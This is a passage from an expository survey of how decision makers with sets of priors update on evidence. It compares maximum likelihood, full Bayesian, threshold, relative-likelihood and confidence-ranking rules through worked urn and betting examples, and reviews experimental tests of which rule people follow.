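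The calculation allows any dependence between the coin and the fight, and the rule selects the prior under which they match with certainty. That dependence is implausible, since a coin toss does not settle a fight. If the set contains only priors under which the two are independent, the report that they match has probability 1/2 whatever the boxer's chance of winning. All the priors then have the same likelihood, so the maximum likelihood rule keeps them all, and the coin's probability dilates to the full range under this rule too.

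This suggests a reasonable defence of dilation at a tie. Once the witness has linked the coin to the fight, the chance of heads is the same as the chance that the boxer won, which was unknown all along. Every prior gave the report the same probability, so there is no reason to discard any. The defence applies equally to full Bayesian updating, so anyone who accepts it can no longer recommend the maximum likelihood rule on the ground that it prevents dilation.

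### Two urns and a reversed preference

Heyen (2017) shows in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* that a single observation can reverse a cautious bettor's preference for known odds. Two urns each contain a black ball, a white ball and a third ball that is either black or white. A fair coin determined the third ball's colour in the first urn, but the bettor knows nothing about how it was chosen in the second. She may bet $1 on drawing black from either urn.

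The chance of black is 1/3 or 2/3, depending on the third ball. For the first urn, the bettor gives each composition probability 1/2, so the bet is worth 50 cents. For the second urn, her set contains every probability from 0 to 1 for each composition, so the worst case is an urn with one black ball. The bet is then worth 33 cents, so she prefers the first urn.

Now someone draws a black ball from each urn, puts it back, and offers the same bets again. For the first urn, Bayes' rule raises the probability of two black balls from 1/2 to 2/3. The next ball is then black with probability

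1/3 · 1/3 + 2/3 · 2/3 = 5/9.

For the second urn, let w be the prior probability that the urn has only one black ball. A black draw has likelihood (2 − w)/3, which is highest at w = 0. The maximum likelihood rule makes the bettor certain of two black balls, so the bet is worth 67 cents.

Heyen's own calculation uses a milder form of the rule, which also keeps priors whose likelihood is at least 4/5 of the highest. The highest is 2/3, so a prior survives if its likelihood is at least 8/15, which means that w is at most 2/5. After conditioning, the probability of one black ball is w/(2 − w), or at most 1/4. The worst case for the next draw is therefore

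1/4 · 1/3 + 3/4 · 2/3 = 7/12.

| Value of a $1 bet on black | Third ball chosen by a fair coin | Third ball chosen in an unknown way |
|---|---|---|
| Before any draw | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| After one black draw, maximum likelihood | 56 cents | 67 cents |
| After one black draw, keeping priors within 4/5 of the highest likelihood | 56 cents | 58 cents |
| After one black draw, full Bayesian updating | 56 cents | 33 cents |

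Under either version of maximum likelihood, the bettor now prefers the urn she knows less about. The reversal disappears if she also keeps priors whose likelihood is less than 3/4 of the highest, because the prior that treats the two compositions as equally likely then survives comfortably. A white draw from each urn does the same for bets on white, so she can foresee before the draws that one ball of either colour will change which urn she prefers.

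Heyen finds this unintuitive because the evidence was the same for both urns. The cautious bettor saw one draw from each, and her preference changed because of how she processed that evidence. Preferring the second urn would be unremarkable if she had seen many more black balls come out of it. A person who maximises expected utility and starts with equal odds for both urns remains indifferent between them. This person's prior for the second urn was in the cautious bettor's initial set, but after the draw the updated belief lies outside the cautious bettor's updated set. Heyen attributes the reversal to this failure to preserve inclusion. The reversal does not come from dynamic inconsistency, because the bettor breaks no earlier plan.

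A supporter of the rule might deny that the evidence was symmetric. Knowing that a fair coin filled the first urn is a reason not to read too much into one black ball, and the bettor has no such reason with the second urn. This describes the calculation correctly, but it means that she values the bet on the second urn more because she knows less about it. If she learned after the draw that a coin had filled the second urn too, her value for the bet would drop from 67 to 56 cents, although the news replaced a complete lack of information with exact odds. A better defence is that the difference shrinks quickly with further evidence. Once each urn has produced five more black balls than white, the odds in favour of two black balls in the first urn are 32 to 1, and the bets on the two urns are worth about 66 and 67 cents.

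### Events that ought to cause surprise

With a single prior, the maximum likelihood rule is Bayes' rule, so the person conditions on whatever happens, however improbable she thought it. Hill opens with a remark by David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, in August 2007 about market moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. Under a bell-shaped distribution, even one such day should practically never occur. An investor with a single prior who updated by Bayes' rule would still use the model that had made such days so improbable.

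Hill's clearest example is another drug trial. A researcher believes that patients are independent and share a recovery rate, which she thinks is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The first patient recovers, the second does not, the third does, and the outcomes keep alternating for 10,000 patients. Since half of them recovered, she becomes practically certain that the rate is 0.5 and gives patient 10,001 an even chance, although most people would expect a recovery. She cannot learn the pattern because she assumed from the start that patients are independent.

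A larger set does not help if all its priors share the mistake. Suppose the set includes every recovery rate, but every prior still treats patients as independent. The maximum likelihood rule selects the prior with rate 0.5 and again predicts an even chance. The rule only compares the priors with one another, so it keeps a prior that predicted very badly if the rest did no better.

The same thing happens in games. In Hill's example, Bob expects Ann to leave a game at her first opportunity, but he assigns a small probability to a slip each time she has to move. Ann stays in twice. If Bob conditions his prior, he still expects her to leave at the next move, although she may well be staying in on purpose. As long as he gives slips a positive probability, however small, he keeps his theory no matter how many times she stays in. If he had given them zero probability, the usual extensions of Bayes'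 rule would have let him drop the theory after her first move.

A good reply to all this is that low probability by itself is no evidence against a hypothesis. Every exact sequence of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so that improbability is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. The alternating record is suspicious only because another hypothesis predicts it far better, so the researcher should have included that hypothesis from the start. With a single prior, she could have given strict alternation a probability of one in a million. Her early bets would have been almost the same, and after about twenty alternating patients she would have thought alternation more likely than independence. Hill objects that such additions complicate the calculations and contradict the assumption of independence on which the researcher bases her ordinary decisions, but these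 drawbacks are minor when the added probability is one in a million.

The reply works much less well with a set of priors and the maximum likelihood rule. Suppose the researcher's set contains her original prior and a second one, under which the first result is equally likely to be a recovery or a failure and the results then alternate for ever. After one recovery and one failure, the second prior has a likelihood of 0.5 and the first a likelihood of 0.15. She discards independence after two patients and is certain that the third will recover. Because the set carries no weights, a prior that she added as a remote possibility counts as much as any other. The rule therefore goes from learning nothing in 10,000 trials to learning far too much in two. Full Bayesian updating would keep both priors however long the results alternated, so after a failure, a bet that the next patient will recover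 would never be worth more than about half its prize.

A person also cannot include an alternative that has not occurred to her. In a financial crisis, an investor may see that her model is wrong without having a better one, and conditioning cannot represent this. Hill's rule, which gives up the less confident beliefs first, lets her move from one prior to many. The maximum likelihood rule only removes priors, so a surprise cannot make her less sure of her model.

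## Rules between discarding almost everything and discarding nothing

Someone who uses the maximum likelihood rule can become certain after one event, while someone who uses full Bayesian updating can learn nothing from a million. Several economists and philosophers have therefore proposed rules that discard some of the less likely priors and keep others. Each of these rules requires its user to choose something, such as a cut-off, and the case for the rule depends partly on whether she has a reason to prefer one choice to another.

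### Likelihood thresholds

The simplest compromise keeps every prior whose likelihood comes close enough to the highest. If m is the highest likelihood of E in C, a likelihood-threshold rule with threshold k keeps the priors with

p(E) ≥ k · m

and conditions them. A threshold of 0 gives full Bayesian updating, and a threshold of 1 gives the maximum likelihood rule. Epstein and Schneider used such a rule in 2007 to study long-run learning, and in 2008 to study asset prices. Matthew Kovach, who calls it partial Bayesian updating in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, lets the threshold vary with the event, so that a person can draw weaker conclusions from a source she trusts less. Philosophers call the rule the alpha cut, after work by Cattaneo and Seamus Bradley.

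Take the device of unknown reliability again, and suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. If the device is correct with probability r, the signal "heads" has likelihood 0.4 + 0.2r, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 requires a likelihood of at least 0.54, so it keeps reliabilities from 0.7 to 1.

| Rule | Reliabilities kept | Probability of heads after the signal "heads" |
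|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.78 to 1 |
| Maximum likelihood rule | 1 | 1 |

Thresholds remove the jump that the maximum likelihood rule makes when the coin's known chance of heads, q, passes 1/2. With a threshold of 0.9, the person keeps every reliability as long as q lies between about 0.474 and 0.526, because every likelihood is then at least 0.9 times the highest. Above 0.526 the lower probability of heads rises steeply but continuously, reaching 0.5 at q = 0.55 and 0.78 at q = 0.6.

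Thresholds also allow learning from complete ignorance. In the drug example, where the set contains every prior over the recovery rate, a threshold of 0.1 gives these probabilities that the next patient will recover:

| Recoveries so far | Maximum likelihood rule | Threshold 0.1 | Full Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.10 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.99 | 0 to 1 |
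| 75 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 0 to 1 |

The range now depends on the sample size, as a statistician's margin of error does. But like maximum likelihood, a threshold rule cannot take into account that the data were improbable under every prior, because it compares priors only with one another.

Kovach derives the rule from two main conditions on choice. Suppose that, before learning E, a person finds an offer that gives f if E occurs and a sure x otherwise at least as good as x for certain. The first condition requires that, after learning E, she find f at least as good as x. This prevents her from adding beliefs that full Bayesian updating would not give her. The second condition requires that if she keeps a prior after E, she also keeps every prior in C that made E at least as probable. This is natural if she treats her priors as the forecasts of different experts, because she cannot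 drop one expert and keep listening to another who predicted worse.

Neither condition determines the threshold. Kovach proves that if two people have the same preferences before updating, the one with the higher threshold is less averse to ambiguity afterwards, so the threshold partly measures caution. Classical statisticians face a similar choice when they set a significance level, and they usually follow convention.

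### A set and its convex hull

The maximum likelihood rule leads to the same choices whether a person starts from a set of priors or from its convex hull. Threshold rules do not, as an urn from Kovach's paper shows. Three priors give red, blue and yellow these probabilities:

| Prior | Red | Blue | Yellow | Likelihood of "not yellow" | Red after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
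| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 1/2, the rule keeps priors with a likelihood of at least 0.45. Someone who considers only the three priors keeps A and B, so the probability of red is between 0.5 and 0.75. Someone who also considers their averages discards C but keeps the average with weight 0.9 on C and 0.1 on A. That average has a likelihood of exactly 0.45, and it lowers the minimum probability of red to 0.3. The two people made the same maxmin choices before the report, but the first now values a unit bet on red at 0.5 and the second at 0.3.

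A person who uses thresholds must therefore decide whether her set includes averages of her priors, even though her earlier choices could never reveal the answer. Kovach assumes convex sets throughout, so the averages are always included.

The same urn also shows that an intermediate rule can produce a strict preference where full Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood both produce indifference. With the full convex set, bets on red and blue are each worth 0.25 under full Bayesian updating and 0.5 under maximum likelihood. With a threshold of 1/2, red is worth 0.3 and blue 0.25, so the person strictly prefers red.

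### The alpha cut and its critics

Defenders of the alpha cut recommend it mainly because it can learn from complete ignorance. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, tested it in a simulated betting game. The players bet on a coin whose fixed bias they do not know. In each of 1,000 rounds they see four more tosses and a randomly drawn price, then bet on heads or tails or abstain. One player starts with a single prior that treats every bias as equally likely. Two others start with a wide set of priors, whose forecasts for heads run from 1 to 99 percent. Both value a bet by giving weight 3/4 to its best case and 1/4 to its worst. One of them updates every prior by conditioning, and the other uses the alpha cut with a threshold of 0.75.

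The two players with sets did about equally well, and both did worse than the single-prior player when the coin was strongly biased. Peden and colleagues conclude that representing ignorance with the alpha cut reduces performance, just as it does with full Bayesian updating.

This result depends on how they apply the threshold. Under their definition, the rule discards priors that made the evidence improbable, but their player also applies the threshold separately to each bet, setting the lower probability of heads at 0.75 times its upper probability and doing the same for tails. After eight heads in nine tosses, its lower probabilities are about 0.74 for heads and 0.69 for tails, which sum to more than 1. With heads priced at 0.70 and tails at 0.30, it bets on tails, whereas the single-prior player bets on heads. If the player applied the threshold once, to the probability of the nine observed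 tosses, its probability of heads would range from roughly 0.8 to 0.94, and it would bet on heads too.

The separate cuts also explain why the player will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, which is the most serious objection Peden and colleagues raise. After three heads in four tosses, the player pays 0.60 for a ticket on heads and 0.60 for a ticket on tails, although only one can win and the prize is 1. Someone who judges bets by their worst case and uses one updated set for both cannot do this, because the lower probabilities of two mutually exclusive events never add up to more than 1.

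Their complaint about what they call local inertia has a similar answer. If the player starts from complete ignorance and sees 200 heads in a row, its probability of heads lies between 0.75 and 1 after the first toss and stays in that range. Anyone who applied the threshold afresh after each toss would get stuck in the same way. Applying it once to all 200 tosses keeps only biases of at least 0.9986, so anyone using the rule has to apply it to the original set and the whole record each time.

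However the threshold is used, it can support strong conclusions from little evidence, and no fixed threshold avoids this in every case. After a single toss that lands heads, a threshold of 0.75 discards the prior that gave heads and tails equal probability. A threshold of about 0.5 or less would avoid this, but a die needs a threshold of about 1/6, and for any fixed threshold there is a lottery with enough tickets to recreate the problem. This happens because a completely ignorant person's set includes, for every ticket, a prior that assigns probability 1 to that ticket winning, so one of these priors always assigned probability 1 to the actual result.

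The remaining objection is that a person can lose money for certain on bets made at different times. In the example with the device, the signal "tails" is most likely if the device is always wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, the person then keeps reliabilities from 0 to 0.3, and heads has a probability between 0.78 and 1, the same range as after the signal "heads". Before the signal, heads had a probability of exactly 0.6, so she would sell a ticket on heads for 61 cents and buy it back for 77 cents after either signal, losing 16 cents. The loss disappears in this case if the threshold is at most 5/6, because the lower probability after either signal is then no higher than 0.6.

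Bradley suggests choosing a low threshold for this reason, but Peden and colleagues consider it an open question whether a low enough threshold always exists. He also suggests that a person could judge a sequence of bets as a whole instead of one at a time. She would then have to remember her past bets, which an expected utility maximiser who conditions a single prior does not need to do.

### Relative maximum likelihood

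Cheng's relative maximum likelihood rule doesn't use a cut-off. It moves every prior part of the way towards the most likely ones. For a number a between 0 and 1, the person conditions each prior in

a · C*(E) + (1 − a) · C,

the set of all averages that give weight a to a most likely prior and weight 1 − a to any prior in C. At a = 0 this is full Bayesian updating, and at a = 1 it is the maximum likelihood rule.

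In the coin example, only r = 1 maximizes the likelihood, so with a = 0.7 the kept reliabilities are 0.7 + 0.3r, which run from 0.7 to 1. The probability of heads is then between 0.78 and 1, the same range as with a threshold of 0.9. The two methods match because these priors form a line with the most likely prior at one end, so a cut-off and a contraction can remove the same part of the line.

Cheng uses a triangle of priors with a single most likely corner to show how a threshold rule and Cheng's rule can differ. A threshold removes the part of the triangle where the likelihood is too low, while Cheng's rule shrinks the whole triangle towards the most likely corner and keeps its shape. The results coincide if the other two corners are equally likely, but otherwise generally differ. In Kovach's urn, Cheng's rule with a = 1/2 moves each prior halfway towards prior A, which gives red a probability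 between 0.42 and 0.62. A threshold low enough to allow 0.42 also keeps prior B, which gives red a probability of 0.75.

Kovach objects that Cheng's rule here excludes prior B, with a likelihood of 0.8, but keeps the average of A and C, with a likelihood of only 0.65. If each prior is an expert's forecast, the person stops listening to the second-best expert but still listens to an average of the best and the worst. Cheng replies that the shape of the original set matters as well as the likelihoods, since a person may take that set very seriously. This reply is more convincing if the set describes one person's state of mind than if it lists rival forecasts.

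Cheng's rule has an advantage over thresholds because it gives the same maxmin choices for a set and its convex hull. Averaging every member of a set with the most likely ones and then taking the hull gives the same result as taking the hull first, and this still holds after conditioning. The rule also allows learning from complete ignorance for any a above 0. With a = 0.1, the probability that the next patient recovers lies between 0.48 and 1 after one recovery, between 0.47 and 0.91 after three recoveries in four patients, and between 0.70 and 0.80 after 75 in 100.

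But the rule still jumps at even odds. With a = 0.7, the probability of heads after the signal "heads" is between 0.70 and 1 if q = 0.501, between 0 and 1 if q = 0.5, and between 0 and 0.30 if q = 0.499. The rule contracts the set toward the most likely prior by a distance that does not depend on the size of that prior's lead. Selling and buying back the ticket on heads also still produces a sure loss at q = 0.6 whenever a is above 1/2.

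Order effects are also harder to avoid under Cheng's rule. In one of Kovach's examples, a person learns two facts in turn. If her threshold at the first step is 6/7 or lower, she discards nothing at that step, so the order doesn't matter. Under Cheng's rule, the order matters in that example for every a above 0.

An observer could work out a from a person's choices. Suppose that after the signal "heads" she values a unit bet on heads at x = 0.778. Completing the bet with x outside the event gives an act worth only 0.467 beforehand, which is 0.311 less than x. Pires's axiom would allow no shortfall. If a prize of 3 or more replaces x outside the event, the completed bet is instead worth 0.133 more than the sure x completed in the same way, whereas Cheng's axiom for maximum likelihood would make the two equal. The parameter a is the weight at which the excess and the shortfall cancel:

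0.7 · 0.133 = 0.3 · 0.311.

Cheng's axioms allow both departures, but only in these directions, and require the same weight for every act. A further axiom makes the weight the same for every event. Without it, a person may lean towards maximum likelihood more after some events than others. The axioms make the weight, *a*, precise as a description of behaviour, but they do not determine which value a person should adopt.

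### Confidence rankings

Hill answers that the right degree of caution depends on what is at stake. In his theory a person has a confidence ranking, which is a nested series of sets of priors. A small set represents many precise beliefs that she holds with little confidence, and a large set represents the few beliefs she is very sure of. The importance of a decision determines which set she applies the maxmin rule to.

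When she learns E, she discards from each set the priors that gave E a probability below some cut-off, and conditions the rest on E. The cut-off is lower for larger sets, because she needs stronger evidence to rule out a prior with high confidence. If no prior in a set passes, she drops the set and uses the next larger one for decisions that relied on it.

Applying every possible cut-off to one set of priors produces a ranking, with full Bayesian updating at one end and the maximum likelihood rule at the other. Hill concludes that these rules update in the same way and differ only in how much confidence a person needs in a belief before acting on it. After 75 recoveries in 100 trials, the venture capitalist might use 0.75 as the probability of recovery for a one-dollar bet, but act as if she knew almost nothing about that probability for an investment that could ruin her.

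The rule can also react to surprise, because it compares each prior's likelihood with a cut-off rather than with the likelihoods of other priors. In the game between Ann and Bob, suppose Bob's original prior gives Ann a probability of 0.1 of staying in by mistake at each move, and his larger set includes a second prior on which she stays in deliberately with probability 0.9 at each move. Let the cut-off be 0.08 for both sets. After Ann stays in once, the original prior has a likelihood of 0.1 and passes. After she stays in again, its likelihood falls to 0.01, so Bob drops it and keeps the second prior, which has a likelihood of 0.81.

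The cut-offs are the weak point. A record becomes less probable as one describes it in more detail, so a fixed cut-off eventually rejects every prior. Hill illustrates the rule with the researcher who expected patients' results to be independent, using a cut-off of 0.05 for her original prior and 0.01 for a larger set that adds priors on which each result depends on the one before. After 10,000 alternating results, she expects the next patient to recover, as he intends.

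But those cut-offs would also reject her original prior after five unremarkable results, such as recovery, recovery, failure, recovery, failure, because it gave that exact record a probability of only about 0.015. Hill's rule allows a different cut-off for each event, so she can avoid this, but only by choosing the cut-off with the event in mind. He remarks that using the same threshold for every event may be more reasonable for likelihood ratios than for probabilities. A likelihood ratio does not fall merely because the record is more detailed, but a prior with no rivals always passes a ratio test, however improbable it made the event.

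### Robust maximum likelihood

Suleymanov's robust maximum likelihood rule has the same initials as Cheng's but is quite different. In the December 2025 version, a person acts on her best guess. After learning E, she takes the plausible priors that give E the highest probability, moves to the one nearest her best guess, and conditions it on E. She therefore always has a single belief, so no event's probability can dilate.

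Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and her best guess is that the device is right three times in four. She thinks its accuracy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, and that it could differ between heads and tails. After the signal "heads", the most likely combination has the device right 90 percent of the time when the coin shows heads and wrong half of the time when it shows tails. Heads then has probability

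(0.6 · 0.9) / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.5) = 0.73.

Bayes' rule applied to her best guess would give 0.82. After "tails" her rule gives 0.45 and Bayes' rule 0.33, so she reacts too weakly to both signals, which psychologists call conservatism. If her best guess for the accuracy were 0.6, her rule would still give 0.73 and 0.45, but Bayes' rule would give 0.69 and 0.5, so she would react too strongly. Suleymanov uses such cases to explain several known biases with one mechanism. The best guess may also have little effect on the result. If the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1 on each side, her probability of heads would stay at 0.6 after either signal, even if her best guess were that the device is usually right.

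Small changes in q have small effects in these examples only because the two accuracies vary independently, which Suleymanov's axioms require. With a single unknown reliability for both sides, the rule gives heads a probability of 1 at q = 0.501 and 0 at q = 0.499, just as maximum likelihood does. At q = 0.5 all the priors tie, and she keeps her best guess. The rule also matches maximum likelihood in the drug example, because only one prior is most likely.

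The rule has no numerical parameter, so the set of plausible priors needs justifying instead. Suleymanov proves that, under his axioms, an observer can generally recover this set from a person's beliefs before and after learning. Suppose a person's best guess gives four states probabilities of 3/8, 2/8, 1/8 and 2/8, and she is sure only of the last figure. When she learns that state 3 is false, she gives state 4 a probability of 1/4, whereas Bayes' rule gives 2/7. She must therefore have raised the combined probability of states 1 and 2 from 5/8 to 3/4, the highest value she finds plausible.

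Suleymanov leaves to future work a version with a threshold, in which the decision maker moves her best guess only as far as she must to reach the priors that pass. For the device with a single reliability, a coin with q = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.9, a best guess of 0.8 for the reliability would stay at 0.8 after the signal "heads", and a best guess of 0.6 would rise to 0.7. This seems a sensible use of a threshold, since weak evidence leads to a small correction.

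In 2021 the economists Gul and Pesendorfer ruled out dilation by requiring that not all news can be bad news. Full Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood both violate this condition when a device of unknown reliability reports the toss of a fair coin, because the worst-case value of a ticket on the coin falls from 0.5 to 0 after either signal. According to Hill and Cheng, the value of an act in Gul and Pesendorfer's approach depends on when the uncertainty resolves, and the update depends on the whole list of possible signals. A person who learns something she had not thought possible has no such list, so she cannot apply the rule.

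### What hangs on the choice

An example that Cheng takes from Beauchêne, Li and Li shows how much a conclusion in economics can depend on the update rule. A sender wants a receiver to take as high an action as possible. The state is low or high with equal probability, and the receiver's payoffs depend on it:

| Action | Receiver's payoff, low state | Receiver's payoff, high state | Sender's payoff |
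|---|---|---|---|
| low | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| middle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| high | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The receiver takes the high action if his probability of the high state is at least 3/4, and the low action if it is below 1/4. The example assumes that he breaks ties in the sender's favour. The sender commits in advance to a device that sends messages with known probabilities in each state. Her best device of this kind moves his probability of the high state to 3/4 half the time and to 1/4 the other half, which earns her 0.5 on average.

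Beauchêne, Li and Li let the sender use two devices without telling the receiver which one is operating. One message implies a probability of 3/4 under both devices. A second implies 1/4 under the first device and 0 under the second, and a third implies the reverse. After the second or third message, a receiver who conditions every prior and judges acts by their worst case values the low action at 2, its value when the probability is 1/4, so he takes the middle action. The sender earns 1/2 + λ/6, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how the devices divide their messages. Her payoff approaches 2/3 as λ approaches 1.

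But when λ is near 1, each of these two messages is much more probable under the device that gives it the meaning 0, at λ/3, than under the other, at (1 − λ)/2. If the receiver follows Cheng's rule with any a above 0, every prior he keeps gives some weight to the likelier device, so the high state has a probability below 1/4 and he takes the low action. The sender's average falls to λ/3, or about 1/3, which is worse than the 0.5 she could earn without ambiguity.

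At λ = 3/5 both devices send each of the two messages with probability 0.2, so the receiver learns nothing from either message about which device is operating. Every rule that compares likelihoods then keeps both devices, and the sender earns 0.6 for any value of a. The sender therefore does gain from ambiguity in this example, but less than claimed for the published scheme.

Under a threshold rule with threshold k, the receiver keeps the less likely device as long as λ is at most 3/(3 + 2k). With k = 0.5, λ can be as high as 3/4, which gives the sender a payoff of 0.625. Her payoff rises gradually towards 2/3 as k falls towards 0. A small move towards maximum likelihood therefore makes the original scheme fail under Cheng's rule, but only slightly lowers the sender's payoff under a threshold rule.

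## How people update in experiments

Full Bayesian updating and the maximum likelihood rule lead to different bets in some simple situations, and economists have used these situations to test which rule people's choices fit. Gilboa and Schmeidler were part of the team that ran the first test. In most tests, more people's choices fit full Bayesian updating than maximum likelihood, but several common reactions to news fit neither.

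### Ellsberg's urn with a report

Michèle Cohen, Jean-Yves Jaffray, Gilboa and Schmeidler published the first test in 2000. They put Ellsberg's two choices to 106 economics students, 44 in interviews and 62 in writing. They then told the students that the drawn ball was not green (their version used yellow instead of green) and asked them to choose again between red and blue. The prizes of 1,000 French francs were hypothetical.

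Before the report, 70 students showed Ellsberg's pattern. Of these, 42 then bet on red, as full Bayesian updating predicts if the set of priors is centred on equal numbers of blue and green balls. Another 17 bet on blue, as maximum likelihood predicts, and 11 were indifferent or undecided. Cohen and colleagues added six students whose answers fit a set of priors in other ways. They attributed 55 percent of the 76 to full Bayesian updating, 29 percent to maximum likelihood and 16 percent to neither.

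A maxmin bettor who prefers "blue or green" to "red or green" must have a prior with more blue balls than red ones, so maximum likelihood updating always leads her to bet on blue after "not green". A bet on red would therefore rule out maximum likelihood, but a bet on blue is compatible with full Bayesian updating too. Suppose a bettor is sure that between 25 and 50 of the 90 balls are blue. She shows Ellsberg's pattern, and if she uses full Bayesian updating after learning "not green", she values red at 30/80, or 0.375, and blue at 25/55, or 0.45. She bets on blue without having discarded any priors, so some of the 17 may have been full Bayesians.

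Another possible explanation for the 42 bets on red is that students who chose red at the start simply stuck to that choice, as dynamic consistency requires when green pays nothing. To identify such students, experimenters also have to ask them to choose again between "red or green" and "blue or green".

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) added that question in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*. In Mannheim, 90 people each made four choices about a bucket of 30 table tennis balls, ten of a known colour and twenty split between two others. Each successful bet paid 4 euros. Participants also rated how strongly they liked each choice, and the experimenters dropped the six who gave a rating of zero, since they were probably indifferent. In the table, "consequentialist" means that a person bet on the same colour in both pairs after the report, and "dynamically consistent" means that they repeated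 both earlier choices.

| After the report | Ambiguity averse | Neutral | Ambiguity loving | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | impossible | 21 | impossible | 21 |
| Consequentialist only | 35 | 3 | 6 | 44 |
| Dynamically consistent only | 6 | impossible | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 46 | 32 | 6 | 84 |

Overall, 77 percent were consequentialist and 32 percent were dynamically consistent. This comparison slightly favours consequentialism, because more combinations of answers count as consequentialist, and random choices would give 50 and 25 percent. But among the people who were not neutral, only 12 percent were dynamically consistent, significantly fewer than chance would produce. Of the 32 people who behaved like expected utility maximisers before the report, 11 did not do so afterwards.

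*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* reports a similar experiment, in which about a third of the participants were ambiguity averse. Most of them were consequentialist, and violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of consequentialism. In *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, the experimenters rejected Bayesian updating of a single prior for more than half of their participants.

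Dominiak and colleagues regard their result as support for theories that keep consequentialism. The result supports those theories as descriptions of behaviour, but data on what people do cannot show which rule is rational. A defender of dynamic consistency can say that most participants made a mistake, as a follower of Savage says of people whose choices fit Ellsberg's pattern.

To compare the two update rules, Dominiak and colleagues looked only at the consequentialists. Of the 35 who were ambiguity averse, 83 percent chose as full Bayesian updating predicts and 17 percent as maximum likelihood predicts. The six who were ambiguity loving split 67 to 33 percent the same way, a difference that was not significant in so small a group. The majority among the ambiguity averse is larger than the one Cohen and colleagues found, but the procedure may explain part of it. The experimenters told subjects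 that if the ball drawn for a question with a report was green, they would keep drawing until they got one that was not. A non-green ball was therefore certain to turn up eventually, whatever the bucket contained.

Every prior gave this outcome the same likelihood, so someone applying maximum likelihood correctly would have kept them all and valued the bets as a full Bayesian does. Dominiak and colleagues note that the report gave no information about the bucket's contents, and that Dubois and Prade recommend full Bayesian updating in such cases. So a bet on the known colour by a participant who understood the procedure is not evidence against maximum likelihood. Cohen and colleagues told their students about a single ball that had already been drawn, which is some evidence about the urn, and found relatively more bets on blue. But their prizes were imaginary and they did not screen out people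 who stuck to their plans, so the difference may have other causes.

### Learning from samples

Maximum likelihood is most natural when the evidence is a sample from an urn whose contents the person wants to learn. Bland and Rosokha (2021), in *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors*, studied this case with 84 students at the University of Texas at Austin. Each urn held four marbles, of which one, two or three were black and the rest white. For the "compound" urn, the experimenters picked at random among urns that the students had seen them fill. For the "ambiguous" urn, the students knew that one marble was black and one white, but had no information about how the other two had been chosen.

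The students priced a bet on black and a bet on white by choosing between each bet and sure amounts from $6 to $30. Each bet paid $33 for its own colour and $5 for the other. They did this before any draws, after three draws with replacement and again after six. For a maxmin bettor, the two prices together show how wide her range of probabilities is at each stage, including before the first draw.

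Bland and Rosokha estimated how many students behaved like Bayesians with a single prior and how many followed a likelihood-threshold rule with a set of priors. They always applied the threshold to the original set, using all the draws so far. The estimates depended heavily on which priors the model allowed. One version allowed only beliefs about the three possible urns, while the other allowed any beta distribution over the chance of black. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

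| Estimated share of students | Beliefs about the three urns | Beta-shaped beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior for both urns | 22% | 60% |
| Single prior for the compound urn, threshold rule for the ambiguous one | 9% | 25% |
| Threshold rule for the compound urn only | 11% | 6% |
| Threshold rule for both urns | 58% | 9% |

The first version, with beliefs about three urns, matches what the students knew, but the second, with beta-shaped beliefs, fits their choices far better, by a factor of about 10⁶⁸ in the odds. Beta-shaped beliefs can move quickly towards the observed frequency, as many students apparently did, whereas beliefs about three urns move slowly. Beta-shaped beliefs can also put the chance of black below 1/4 or above 3/4, which none of the urns allowed. This is not the main reason for the better fit, since the shares hardly changed when Bland and Rosokha confined the beliefs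 to the range from 1/4 to 3/4.

The experiment gives limited support to threshold updating. About a third of the students used it for the ambiguous urn, with an average threshold of 0.83, much closer to maximum likelihood than to full Bayesian updating. At that threshold, three black draws are enough to discard the prior that is certain of an evenly mixed urn, because the draws are less than a third as likely under that prior as under the one that is certain of three black marbles. Bland and Rosokha also describe an earlier experiment with 113 participants, in which Moreno and Rosokha estimated one model for everyone and found that people gave new draws too much weight when the urn was ambiguous.

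Bid and ask prices can also separate the rules. Ngangoue (2021), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, asked participants for both prices for an asset with an ambiguous payoff distribution as information arrived gradually. A maxmin trader bids the lowest expected value across her set of priors and, if she must supply the asset, asks the highest. The gap therefore reflects which priors she has kept, and it closes if she keeps only one. Ngangoue found that 54 percent of participants quoted prices in line with full Bayesian updating and 35 percent in line with maximum likelihood updating.

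These figures matter for economic models, although they do not show who was right. For example, Beauchêne, Li and Li designed their ambiguous persuasion scheme for receivers who condition every prior, and almost half of Ngangoue's participants did not behave that way.

### Sources of unknown reliability

Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva tested the case in which a fair bet should become ambiguous after any message. Participants held a bet on a draw with known, even odds, then received a message about the result. Whether the message was truthful depended on a second draw, from a bag with an unknown mixture of two colours. As in the earlier example of the signalling device, every prior gives each message a probability of 1/2, so full Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood both keep every prior. Under either rule, a maxmin bettor should then value the bet much less.

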